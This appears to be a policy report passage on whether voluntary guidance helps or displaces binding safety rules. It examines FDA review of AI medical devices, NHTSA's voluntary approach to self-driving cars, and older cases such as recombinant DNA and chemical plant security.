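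Testing with real users would show how often doctors catch such errors. The FDA does not specify what kind of usability test would demonstrate independent review, although it may ask a company for such evidence if it doubts that a product qualifies. Until it asks, the developer decides whether its own product meets the criterion.

Goodman and Morgan want researchers to study how AI tools should pass information to doctors, for example whether a tool should list every possible diagnosis or only the most likely ones. With too little information, doctors could miss a serious illness, and with too much, they could order needless tests. Goodman and Morgan support wider access to medical advice and are cautiously enthusiastic about the new tools. But they warn that companies will hold most of the data on how the tools perform, so independent research will depend on their agreeing to share it.

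### How much FDA review establishes

Even among the AI devices that the FDA reviews, few have public evidence from registered clinical trials. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for public evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. Twelve had posted results, twelve had peer-reviewed publications, and three had been tested in a trial that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy.

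The count probably misses some trials, because the researchers found registrations mainly through links in the FDA's summaries. It also sets a high standard. A program that measures a tumour on a scan can be useful if it measures correctly, and a trial large enough to show an effect on deaths might be impractical. Even so, 3 out of 1,357 is very few, and accurate software may not help patients if doctors ignore it or overreact to it.

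Evidence of accuracy is more common, though not universal. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) covered 903 devices. *Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA* (Hayes, 2025) reports that 505 of them (56%) had a clinical performance study when the FDA authorised them. Almost a quarter had none, and for the rest the public documents didn't include this information. The most common design was retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the software on existing records or images. In a separate sample of 691 devices, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found six with a randomised trial.

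The gaps exist because most AI devices reach the market by showing substantial equivalence to an older device, which may itself have had little clinical testing. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers behind the count of 1,357, told AuntMinnie that clearance is "the beginning of due diligence, not the end" (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*).

Recalls offer a rough check on whether the missing clinical validation studies matter. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, a total of 182 times. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8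 times the odds of a recall.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 903 devices and found a similar pattern, but also a reason to doubt it.

| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Without one | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
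| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to have been recalled. But recall rates differed even more between software alone and software combined with hardware, and a scanner can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. The gap shrank once Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other characteristics. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty range for each estimate runs from below 2% to above 12%. Lee, Kramer and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their figure of 2.8 may be too high. The two studies also draw on much the same list of devices, so neither independently confirms the other.

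The recall studies suggest that clinical testing before sale helps, but they don't establish how much. They also can't show whether reviewed products are safer than unreviewed ones, because nobody keeps a comparable list of unreviewed tools. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements, including injury reporting, for tools covered by its enforcement discretion, so a low number of known failures among them would be hard to interpret.

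So FDA review gave only partial assurance of safety, and products that no longer need it under the January guidance may still have some. FDA reviewers can reject a device, and they see evidence that the public doesn't, but for many AI devices that evidence may amount to a comparison with an older product and a test on stored data. A hospital that carefully studies the published validation of an unreviewed heart-risk program could know more about it than about some cleared devices. But FDA review happens once for everybody, and without it each hospital has to evaluate the product itself or trust the seller. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that academic medical centres like hers examine AI tools closely. A small rural hospital is less likely to have the staff to do that.

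The researchers, several of them at MIT, who counted the 1,357 devices told AuntMinnie that their most immediate change at the FDA would be to require companies to publicly register prospective trials of Class II and III AI devices in advance. Registration would make it harder for a company to hide a disappointing result. They also propose three stages of evidence: tests on diverse existing data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several hospitals afterwards.

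The proposal would improve evidence mainly for products that the FDA already reviews. Software that Congress exempted is not legally a device, so a rule for devices would not cover it. Tools under enforcement discretion are legally devices, but the FDA would have to choose to enforce the new rule against them. If it did not, stricter standards for reviewed products could give companies another reason to design software that avoids review. A better registry would need to include unreviewed tools, which might require a new law.

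### The discussion paper on generative AI

By September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. On 18 August it published a paper with 26 questions about how it should regulate such devices, and invited comments until 19 October. The FDA says on the web page introducing the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and takes no position on whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

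The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that this scale runs from giving general information, through giving advice that directs someone's actions, to acting under supervision or entirely alone. Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice would not lower its score on this scale. The second scale measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

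Nobody can test a generative model on every question it might receive. The FDA is therefore considering an evaluation inspired by how doctors qualify, with exams (benchmarks, for software) and a period of supervision. Many products run on a model that another company built. That company could file confidential information about its model with the FDA, and reviewers could use it when they assess a product. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each product's maker would still have to show that the product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

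The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), sent on the last day for comments, supports the two scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, companies and reviewers could place similar products differently. The Chamber does not want the scales to become a new classification system in practice, a concern similar to its earlier complaint that guidance for banks had turned into regulation. It would rather companies test specific tasks than try to prove general "competency", and it objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it.

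Its best argument is that companies will design around a sharp boundary instead of reducing the risk if a small difference in how they describe a product greatly changes what the FDA requires. The same objection applies to the January guidance, which the Chamber's members have more reason to like. To avoid review, a company could present a prediction about the next day as one about the next month, even if doctors would use it in the same way.

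Companies differ on how much they need specific guidance from the FDA. The chief executive of Aidoc, which is developing a generative tool that reads chest X-rays, told MedTech Dive that it would be helpful but not critical. If Levy Friedman is right that other companies are avoiding regulated products until they know what the FDA expects, clear requirements could bring more of them into review. Guidance that set out such requirements would resemble the heart device criteria that Stern studied and could increase both deployment and safety assurance.

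The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Patients might get useful tools sooner, and monitoring could catch problems that no test before sale would reveal, such as a model that gets worse after an update. But this only works if companies report failures and the FDA can act on the reports. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority, which would have to come from Congress, while the ideas for review before sale appear to fit the FDA's existing processes.

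## Automated driving under a decade of voluntary federal guidance

Cars, unlike medical devices, don't need a US agency's approval before they go on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes binding safety standards, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates defects and oversees recalls after vehicles are on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers, but not how well a car drives itself, because the people who wrote them assumed that a human would be driving.

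Unlike the FDA with antibody tests, NHTSA therefore had no review to waive when companies began testing self-driving cars on public roads. It had to decide whether to create new requirements, and from 2016 it relied on voluntary guidance instead.

### Twelve safety elements and no pass mark

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Automated Vehicles* describes the first version of the federal guidance, a 2016 policy with a 15-point "Safety Assessment" for developers and a model policy for states. In 2017 the department replaced that policy with NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which covers systems that can do all of the driving in at least some conditions. It excludes driver assistance, where a person has to keep watching the road.

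NHTSA listed 12 safety elements for companies to consider:

- system safety
- the operational design domain (the conditions in which the company intends the system to drive)
- detecting and responding to objects and events
- falling back to a safe state when something goes wrong
- validation methods
- the interface between human and machine
- cybersecurity
- protection of occupants in a crash
- behaviour after a crash
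- data recording
- consumer education
- compliance with federal, state and local law

For each element, NHTSA gave a goal and some ways to reach it. For data recording, for example, a car should store enough information to reconstruct a crash, including whether the system or a person was in control. For compliance with the law, NHTSA discussed a car that must cross a double line to pass a broken-down vehicle. It expected systems to handle this safely and encouraged companies to document how they would independently assess such situations.

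These are sensible things for an engineer to consider, but NHTSA set no criteria for passing. It wrote that no single standard existed for measuring a company's approach, and that the guidance had "no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism".

NHTSA also encouraged companies to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment stating, for each element, that they had considered it or that it did not apply. NHTSA wanted these documents to be concise and free of confidential information, and described them as a chance for companies to showcase their approach. A company could therefore follow the instructions without reporting any test results. Companies did not have to publish an assessment, or delay testing or deployment until they had, and the assessments they did publish were not subject to NHTSA approval.

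A self-assessment like this is not safety assurance, because nobody with the power to reject it has to examine it. State governments might have required such a review, and NHTSA suggested information they could request from companies applying to test. But the agency "strongly" encouraged states not to write the guidance into law, arguing that conflicting rules could impede deployment.

Safety groups objected early. In its *AV 3.0 Comment* (2018) on the next edition of the guidance, the Center for Auto Safety accused the department of promoting "unexamined, unlicensed, unregulated, and unsafe" vehicles on public roads. The first three adjectives fairly described federal policy, although some states issued permits. The fourth doesn't follow from them, since a car that no official has examined may still be safe.

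### What companies published

By the summer of 2020, 66 companies had the permits California required for testing self-driving vehicles, but only 23 of them had published the voluntary federal self-assessment. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* reports these figures from a talk by Ensar Becic of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The low share fits Parrillo's finding that companies follow guidance most closely when they need the issuing agency's consent, because these companies did not need it.

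The assessments also varied in quality. Becic said that some were detailed and technical, "while some are marketing brochures", but he did not say how many fell into each group. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* is harsher, concluding that the assessments have very limited benefit and that many lack meaningful safety or technical information. The NTSB says this is because the assessments are voluntary and NHTSA doesn't evaluate them.

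NHTSA's own instructions probably contributed to assessments that looked like brochures. The agency suggested that companies keep their assessments short, leave out anything confidential and confirm that they had considered all 12 elements.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first fatal crash of a test vehicle controlled by a self-driving system still in development. The NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019 and later summarised the findings in a letter to NHTSA (NTSB, 2021).

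The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to supervise the system, was distracted. Uber had also switched off the automatic emergency braking and collision warning that Volvo had built into the car, without fully replacing what they did. This removed a second layer of protection, but it broke no federal standard, because none required a minimum level of collision avoidance. (NHTSA later adopted a requirement for automatic emergency braking, then moved to delay it, as reported in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.)

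The NTSB found serious deficiencies in how Uber managed safety risks and in how NHTSA and Arizona oversaw testing. Arizona had no application process focused on safety, and it did not create one after the crash. Uber, however, began leaving Volvo's braking system on during tests, put a second operator in each car and adopted a safety management system, a company-wide process, common in aviation, for finding and reducing risks.

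The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from every company testing on public roads and check whether each company's plans included appropriate safeguards, such as operator monitoring. The NTSB also wanted states to have experts review a company's safety plan before granting a permit.

NHTSA (2020) declined, saying it knew of no consensus among developers about how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective. It considered the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to revisit the recommendations once there was more agreement. The NTSB rated this response unacceptable and still does not list either one as closed.

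NHTSA had good reason not to grade companies' assessments. Nobody had agreed on how to measure whether a system drove well enough, and if the agency had accepted reports it couldn't judge, the public might have thought they were approved. That didn't justify letting companies submit nothing. A reviewer also wouldn't have needed a measure of driving skill to address the failures in Tempe. The reviewer could have asked how Uber knew that its operators were watching the road, and what would stop the car if its software missed a pedestrian.

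A reviewer also has to check whether the answers are true. The NTSB investigated a minor crash in Las Vegas involving a self-driving shuttle on its first day of operation. Keolis, which ran the shuttle, had told NHTSA in a mandatory import declaration that a trained attendant would always be in a position to take control, but the attendant did not have easy access to the manual controller. In this case, even a mandatory declaration did not ensure that the company's statement was true.

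### Whether the guidance sped up deployment

The guidance gave companies no new permission. Federal law already allowed a car that had a steering wheel and pedals and met the ordinary standards, whatever software controlled it. At most, companies may have taken the guidance as a sign that a strict rule was unlikely soon. In the worked example on the value of waiting, a lower chance of a strict rule can lead a company to launch earlier, but only if legal uncertainty was delaying the launch.

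The timing of robotaxi growth suggests that other factors mattered more than federal guidance. NHTSA issued its main guidance in 2017 and last supplemented it in 2020, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington. Paid robotaxi services have grown a great deal since then under the same documents, so the guidance can't explain the timing of that growth. Better technology and large investments are more likely reasons. According to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), Amazon alone paid $1.2 billion for the robotaxi company Zoox and hopes eventually to build as many as 10,000 vehicles a year.

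Binding rules have had a clearer effect. Zoox designed a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, which federal standards did not allow, so it needed an exemption before it could charge for rides. It applied in September 2025 and received the exemption at the end of July 2026. At about that time it had 105 vehicles on public roads, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Waymo, the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States, needed no exemption because it puts its software in cars with steering wheels and pedals. Its fleet appears to number in the thousands, based on how many vehicles it recalled in 2026. Both companies were subject to the same voluntary guidance. The exemption process kept Zoox from selling rides for ten months, though Waymo's other advantages also explain part of the difference in fleet size.

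Federal rules on warning lights were a similar practical barrier to driverless trucks with nobody on board. The agency that regulates commercial trucks refused the developer Aurora an exemption. Aurora sued but dropped the case in October 2025, and in January 2026 the agency granted a temporary waiver, which other operators could also request. The waiver, a form of enforcement discretion, removed a legal barrier, which the guidance on safety elements never did.

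### States with and without permits

State law offers another comparison, because the federal guidance applied everywhere while state requirements differed.

| Place | State or local requirement | Testing and services |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Minimal restrictions, with no safety-focused application at the time of the 2018 crash | Uber tested there until the crash |
| California | A permit for testing | 66 companies had permits by 2020; Zoox has offered free rides in San Francisco since 2025 |
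| Washington, DC | A driver in the vehicle | No driverless services |

The rule in Washington, DC keeps out all driverless services. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the city council held a hearing in July 2026 on a bill that would allow them under a permit system, and companies spoke in favour. A state can evidently require an application before testing without keeping companies away, since California does so and has attracted dozens of developers.

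The comparison can't show how many more companies would have come to California without permits, because many developers have their engineers there and would want to test nearby under almost any rules. Studying a rule change within a single state would be more informative. In April 2026, for example, California created a legal way for self-driving trucks to operate on its roads. Researchers could measure how the number of trucks and the miles they drive changed afterward, and compare that with the change in states whose rules stayed the same.

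These differences suggest that state law has more influence than federal guidance over where driverless cars can operate. The federal guidance may have affected state law by discouraging states from making its safety elements compulsory. Some states set their own requirements anyway. Many did not, but they could have had other reasons for not regulating testing, such as hoping to attract companies.

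### A voluntary programme that few companies wanted

In the last weeks of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed a more demanding voluntary programme called AV STEP. Under the proposal (NHTSA, 2024), companies would apply with an independent assessment of their safety processes, including the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). They would then report to the agency regularly and after certain events. In return, some could get exemptions from vehicle standards, although the programme was also open to vehicles that were already legal.

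NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, the agency had wanted to oversee a substantial share of self-driving operations, but industry comments indicated that participation would be "minimal". Safety groups thought a voluntary programme would cover too few companies. The Trump administration also had political reasons to drop the idea, since it had already announced its own framework in 2025.

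AV STEP would have provided some real safety assurance, but hardly any companies seemed likely to join. A company like Waymo can already operate without the programme, so joining would bring outside scrutiny and little benefit. By comparison, a third of California's permit holders published the 2017 self-assessment, which required almost nothing. An agency can attract companies to a demanding voluntary programme by offering something they need, but it has little to offer those already free to deploy.

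### What the crash reports show

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes that involve self-driving systems or advanced driver assistance. Before the order, the agency learned about such crashes haphazardly, from the news, the police or companies that chose to tell it. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) states that the agency received reports of 517 crashes involving self-driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance between June and the end of December 2025. It also states that the agency's follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls from June 2025 to July 2026.

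One of the investigations concerns Avride, which operates in Texas. NHTSA opened it in May 2026 after reviewing footage and Avride's own crash reports. The agency said each crash involved the system's competence at changing lanes, responding to other vehicles in or entering its lane, or responding to stationary objects partly blocking the lane ahead. These are basic driving skills, and NHTSA had listed detecting and responding to objects among the 12 elements of its 2017 guidance. But under the voluntary approach, no federal official had to check for these skills before the cars were on the road.

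Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The company suspended its freeway service and has faced scrutiny because its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles after one struggled to get through heavy smoke.

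None of this shows that self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Calculating a crash rate from the 517 crashes requires the number of miles driven. If the cars drove 50 million miles in those months, they had about 10 reported crashes per million miles, and if they drove 200 million, they had fewer than three. (Both mileages are invented for illustration.) A fair comparison would also require a rate for human drivers on similar roads, counting crashes of similar severity. Minor crashes are especially hard to compare because people often don't report them to the police, while a company covered by the order has to report every crash that meets the order's terms. It is also impossible to tell from a crash count who was at fault.

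So these figures are consistent with a fleet that is much safer than human drivers and with one that is worse. But they show that NHTSA learned more from compulsory reports than from voluntary assessments. Compulsory reporting gave the agency facts about particular failures, though only after a crash, and it could then use its existing powers to have those failures fixed across a whole fleet.

A fall in the number of reported crashes after June 2025 could partly reflect new reporting rules. In April 2025 NHTSA amended the order for the third time. It dropped some kinds of crash that had seldom led to follow-up, stopped asking several companies to report the same crash, and no longer required monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. Companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before.

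### The federal record up to late 2026

| Date | Federal step | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Policy with a 15-point safety assessment | No |
| 2017 | Guidance with 12 safety elements | No |
| December 2020 | Notice asking whether to use guidance, regulation or both | No |
| 2021 | Order to report crashes | Yes |
| January 2025 | Proposal for AV STEP | No; voluntary, and withdrawn in June 2026 |
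| March 2026 | Start of work on performance requirements | Only once NHTSA issues a final rule |
| July 2026 | Exemption for Zoox | Its conditions bind Zoox |
| September 2026 | National strategy | No |

NHTSA is now doing two kinds of work on binding standards. The first removes requirements that make no sense without a human driver. In 2026 it proposed to exempt vehicles without manual controls from rules on windscreen wipers, defrosters and gear displays, and to drop the requirement that they have brake pedals. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance as other cars, but the agency acknowledged that the brake standard does not address whether the software brakes at the right moment.

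On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would develop performance requirements for self-driving systems. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes a list of driving competencies, each with objective and repeatable tests, and gives October 2026 as the planned date for a first request for comments. It labels the rule "deregulatory", apparently because a single federal approach would spare companies from having to follow different laws in different states. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, told Bloomberg that officials aim to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends.

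That leaves until January 2029, a short time for a rule that has barely begun. NHTSA is funding a $5 million consortium of experts to gather data for the standards, one of several measures it describes in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. But the consortium is due to run for three years from July 2026, so part of its work may come too late. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety warned that the consortium should not substitute for binding federal requirements.

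In June the United States also voted for a United Nations regulation on self-driving systems. Its requirements include a safety management system, a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment. American companies don't have to follow it unless NHTSA adopts it through its own rulemaking.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, published on 3 September 2026, lists the first competency standards under safety and "regulatory certainty" as a separate objective. The department evidently expects strict, predictable rules to be compatible with faster deployment. Morrison similarly argued for objective tests, which would let a manufacturer know for certain whether its vehicle complies.

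### The Zoox exemption

The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, a total nearly 50 times its current fleet. Zoox still needs state and local approval to charge for rides. To grant this type of exemption, NHTSA generally has to find that the exemption serves the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets the standards. NHTSA also invited public comments on the application and received more than a hundred.

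Because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, Zoox went through a federal examination that Waymo avoided. Both companies' cars drive themselves, which is a riskier change than removing the controls, but only an unusual cabin triggers the review.

NHTSA's initial authorisation sets conditions on how Zoox's vehicles may operate, which the agency can loosen or tighten as the technology develops. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* notes that Zoox must keep reporting data. This approach lets NHTSA start with a limited service and respond to what happens. However, Reason, a libertarian magazine, raises the concern that oversight designed to evolve with Zoox's technology will favour Zoox over later applicants.

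NHTSA also published interim guidance on how to apply for such exemptions. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had acknowledged criticism that the process took years, and NHTSA blamed part of the delay on long exchanges with applicants about missing information. In the new guidance, the agency explains what evidence it finds most useful and includes a section on self-driving vehicles. This is much closer to the FDA's criteria for heart devices, which Stern studied, than to the 12 safety elements. If it works, companies will deploy sooner and the agency will still examine their evidence first.

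### Did the guidance postpone binding rules or prepare them?

The best evidence that guidance postponed a rule is NHTSA's 2020 reply to the NTSB. After a death, the NTSB had asked NHTSA to require companies to submit an assessment, and NHTSA gave its existing voluntary approach as a reason to refuse. The requirement would have taken little effort, and NHTSA had already written the template. The agency would probably have found it harder to refuse if it had had no voluntary programme to point to.

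The case is weaker for performance standards. NHTSA asked for comments on a safety framework in December 2020, and in 2026 it was again preparing to ask for comments at an equally early stage. But federal law requires vehicle standards to be objective and practicable, and a test of driving skill that meets those conditions is hard to design. That difficulty and two changes of administration would have slowed a rule even without guidance.

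NHTSA presented the voluntary approach as a step toward agreed methods of evaluation, but it was poor preparation for them. The assessments had little technical content and gave the agency little to base a standard on, and in 2026 it was paying a consortium to gather the data.

Softer measures did more to prepare the way for rules when they addressed a specific problem. NHTSA is drafting a regulation to make its crash reporting order permanent, after several years of learning which reports are useful. On 8 July 2026 it sent companies a letter, with no legal force, about self-driving cars that get in the way of emergency crews. Later that month Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards on this problem within two years, with civil penalties for violations. Holland & Knight (2026) describes the bill as turning the agency's informal pressure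 into binding law. Cities had experienced the problem first. NACTO, an association of city transport departments, complains in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) that crews can't move the cars quickly from emergency scenes.

NHTSA is updating its technical guidance for the first time since 2017. The new version will still be voluntary and will cover emergency crews, remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and safety management systems. Uber adopted a safety management system only after the death in Tempe.

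Even the planned performance standards would not create premarket review. NHTSA told Reason that companies would certify their own compliance, as carmakers do now. A company that failed the tests could face a recall or penalties, whereas no company has ever risked either by ignoring the 12 voluntary safety elements. But unless a state asked to see the test results first, the company's cars could carry passengers before anyone outside the company had checked those results.

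## Whether soft law displaces binding safety requirements

To prove that soft law displaced a binding safety requirement, one has to show that a rule was coming and that the soft law delayed, weakened or stopped it. The best evidence would be officials citing a voluntary programme as their reason for abandoning a bill that had passed a committee or a rule on an agency's agenda. NHTSA cited its voluntary approach in 2020 when it refused to make self-driving car companies submit safety assessments, but it might have refused anyway.

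The absence of a rule is weak evidence that a voluntary programme displaced it, since most bills in Congress fail with or without such a programme. Governments also often choose soft law because they lack the votes or the legal authority for a rule, so critics may blame the programme for something it didn't cause. It is just as easy to mistake a programme that delayed a rule for a helpful first step towards it. Companies tend to volunteer when they expect a rule soon, so a rule often follows a voluntary programme, even if the programme held it up for years.

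### Doing just enough to avoid a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, models how companies can prevent a law by cutting pollution voluntarily. The companies first decide how much to cut. The public then decides whether to spend money and effort campaigning for a law. The companies can't stop a campaign, but their cuts can make one less worthwhile, because a law adds less once companies have done part of what it would require.

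Suppose a law would give the public protection worth 100, and a campaign for it would cost 40 and be certain to succeed (these numbers are invented). If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up with a net gain of 60. If companies first provide protection worth 60, a law would add only 40, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so the public does not campaign. More generally, if a campaign costs *c* and has a chance *p* of succeeding, companies can prevent it by providing protection worth 100 − *c*/*p*.

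| Cost of a campaign | Chance that it succeeds | Voluntary protection that prevents it | What the public could expect from campaigning if companies did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 80 | 80 |
| 40 | 100% | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| 40 | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 40% | 0 | 0 |

The public never gets the full 100, but the companies' voluntary action doesn't leave it worse off in any of these cases. The public saves the cost of the campaign and, where the campaign might have failed, avoids that risk. So displacement isn't always bad for the public. But the companies offer only as much as the threat of a law forces them to, and they offer nothing when a campaign has little chance of success.

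Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in US states around 1990. Releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, as the model predicts if membership makes a campaign for new laws more credible. Those states may also have had greener customers or stricter officials, so the threat of new laws may not explain the whole difference.

The public can lose if it overestimates what companies are doing. In the second row of the table, suppose people believe the voluntary protection is worth 60 when it is worth 20. They don't campaign and end up with 20, whereas a campaign would have left them with 60 after costs. They can also lose if companies drop the protection later, when public attention has moved on and a new campaign would cost more than it could win.

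Both problems are probably worse for AI than for pollution. A factory that has installed a filter saves little by removing it, and neighbours can measure its emissions. An AI company can quickly rewrite its safety policy, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it followed the old one.

### Experiments on support for regulation

The model assumes that voluntary action makes people less willing to fight for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. They told participants about voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own environmental harm, and measured how this changed participants' support for government regulation.

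Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules, even activists, who might have been expected to dismiss such programmes as public relations. The results for activists and officials matter most, because activists organise the campaigns and officials write the rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

*Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports from six experiments that people supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a milder policy, which would enroll households in green electricity unless they opted out. The researchers attribute this to false hope of an easy fix. Telling people how little the milder policy would achieve helped to remove the effect. If the same is true of AI policy, voluntary commitments should weaken support for a law less when the public knows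 how well companies have kept them.

These experiments establish that displacement is psychologically plausible, but not how often it happens. A person who feels slightly less keen on regulation after reading a short passage may still vote for it, and a law can fail for many other reasons. The experiments also concerned the environment, where people have decades of experience with both regulation and broken promises. Researchers could repeat them cheaply for AI by telling half of a sample of legislative staff about real company commitments, then asking the whole sample about a specific bill.

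### How soft law can prepare for a law

Other scholars see soft law as a stage on the way to binding rules. Abbott and Snidal made the classic version of this argument, about treaties, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). Governments that don't yet understand a problem can accept a loose commitment, learn from it and tighten it later. With a new technology, a voluntary programme can give officials some expertise and get companies and regulators to use the same terms for the same tests. A legislature can then require practices that people already know how to carry out.

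Voluntary action can also weaken companies' resistance to a law. A company that has already paid for safety measures would lose less from a law requiring them, and may want one to bind rivals that spend less on safety. Campaigners in the model would then be more likely to succeed. In the third row of the table, companies prevent a campaign by providing 50. If their opposition then weakens and the chance of success rises from 80% to 100%, a law would add 50, which exceeds the campaign's cost of 40, so the campaign would go ahead.

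The two views therefore differ on whether voluntary action reduces demand for a law more than it reduces opposition to one. The answer could easily vary by technology.

### Three older programmes

Genetic engineering is probably the most successful example of soft law being used in place of a statute. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, issued safety guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The guidelines bound only researchers it funded, so companies could ignore them. Over the next two years, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, several of which would have extended controls to everyone, but none became law.

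The guidelines probably contributed to the failure of the national bills, since opponents could point to a working system. But scientists also lobbied hard against legislation, and new experiments suggested that the risks were smaller than people had feared. No disasters happened, and NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated, which is easier than amending a statute. Cambridge, Massachusetts, used the text of the guidelines for a local law that bound all laboratories there, including private ones.

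In January 2008 the EPA asked companies to volunteer information about nanoscale materials, which are made of extremely small particles and can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. Companies could submit what they already knew or agree to run new tests. According to the EPA's interim report a year later, 29 companies and associations had supplied information on 123 materials, but only four companies had agreed to new testing. The EPA estimated that it had received no information on roughly 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on sale.

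The EPA ended the programme in 2009, proposed a binding reporting rule in 2015 and finished it in January 2017. The agency already had the legal power to demand information in 2008, but it spent two years learning that companies would not volunteer enough. Supporters of soft law can say that the programme prepared the rule by proving this. The programme can't account for most of the delay, because the rule took more than seven years after the programme ended. The rule only required companies to report existing information once, with no new safety tests.

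The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a more mixed case. Canadian producers started it in 1985, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the main US trade association adopted it in 1988. The programme did not prevent binding rules. In 1986 Congress required companies to disclose toxic releases, and in 1990 it ordered new accident prevention rules.

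Chemical plant security after 11 September 2001 looks much more like displacement. In July 2002 a Senate committee voted 19 to 0 for a bill that would have required chemical plants to assess their vulnerability and, where practicable, switch to safer processes. The trade association, which had adopted a security code under Responsible Care the month before, opposed the bill and pointed to its code. The bill never became law. The code covered only a small minority of the roughly 15,000 plants that had to file accident plans with the EPA. A March 2003 GAO report concluded in its title that the extent of security preparedness was unknown.

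Congress authorised binding security standards in 2006 but barred officials from insisting on any particular measure, which ruled out the requirement for safer processes. A unanimous committee vote is unusually good evidence that a rule was coming. But the code was only one of the industry's arguments, and the companies would have lobbied against mandatory process changes without it. The trade association came to support federal legislation, as companies that have paid for a voluntary programme sometimes do.

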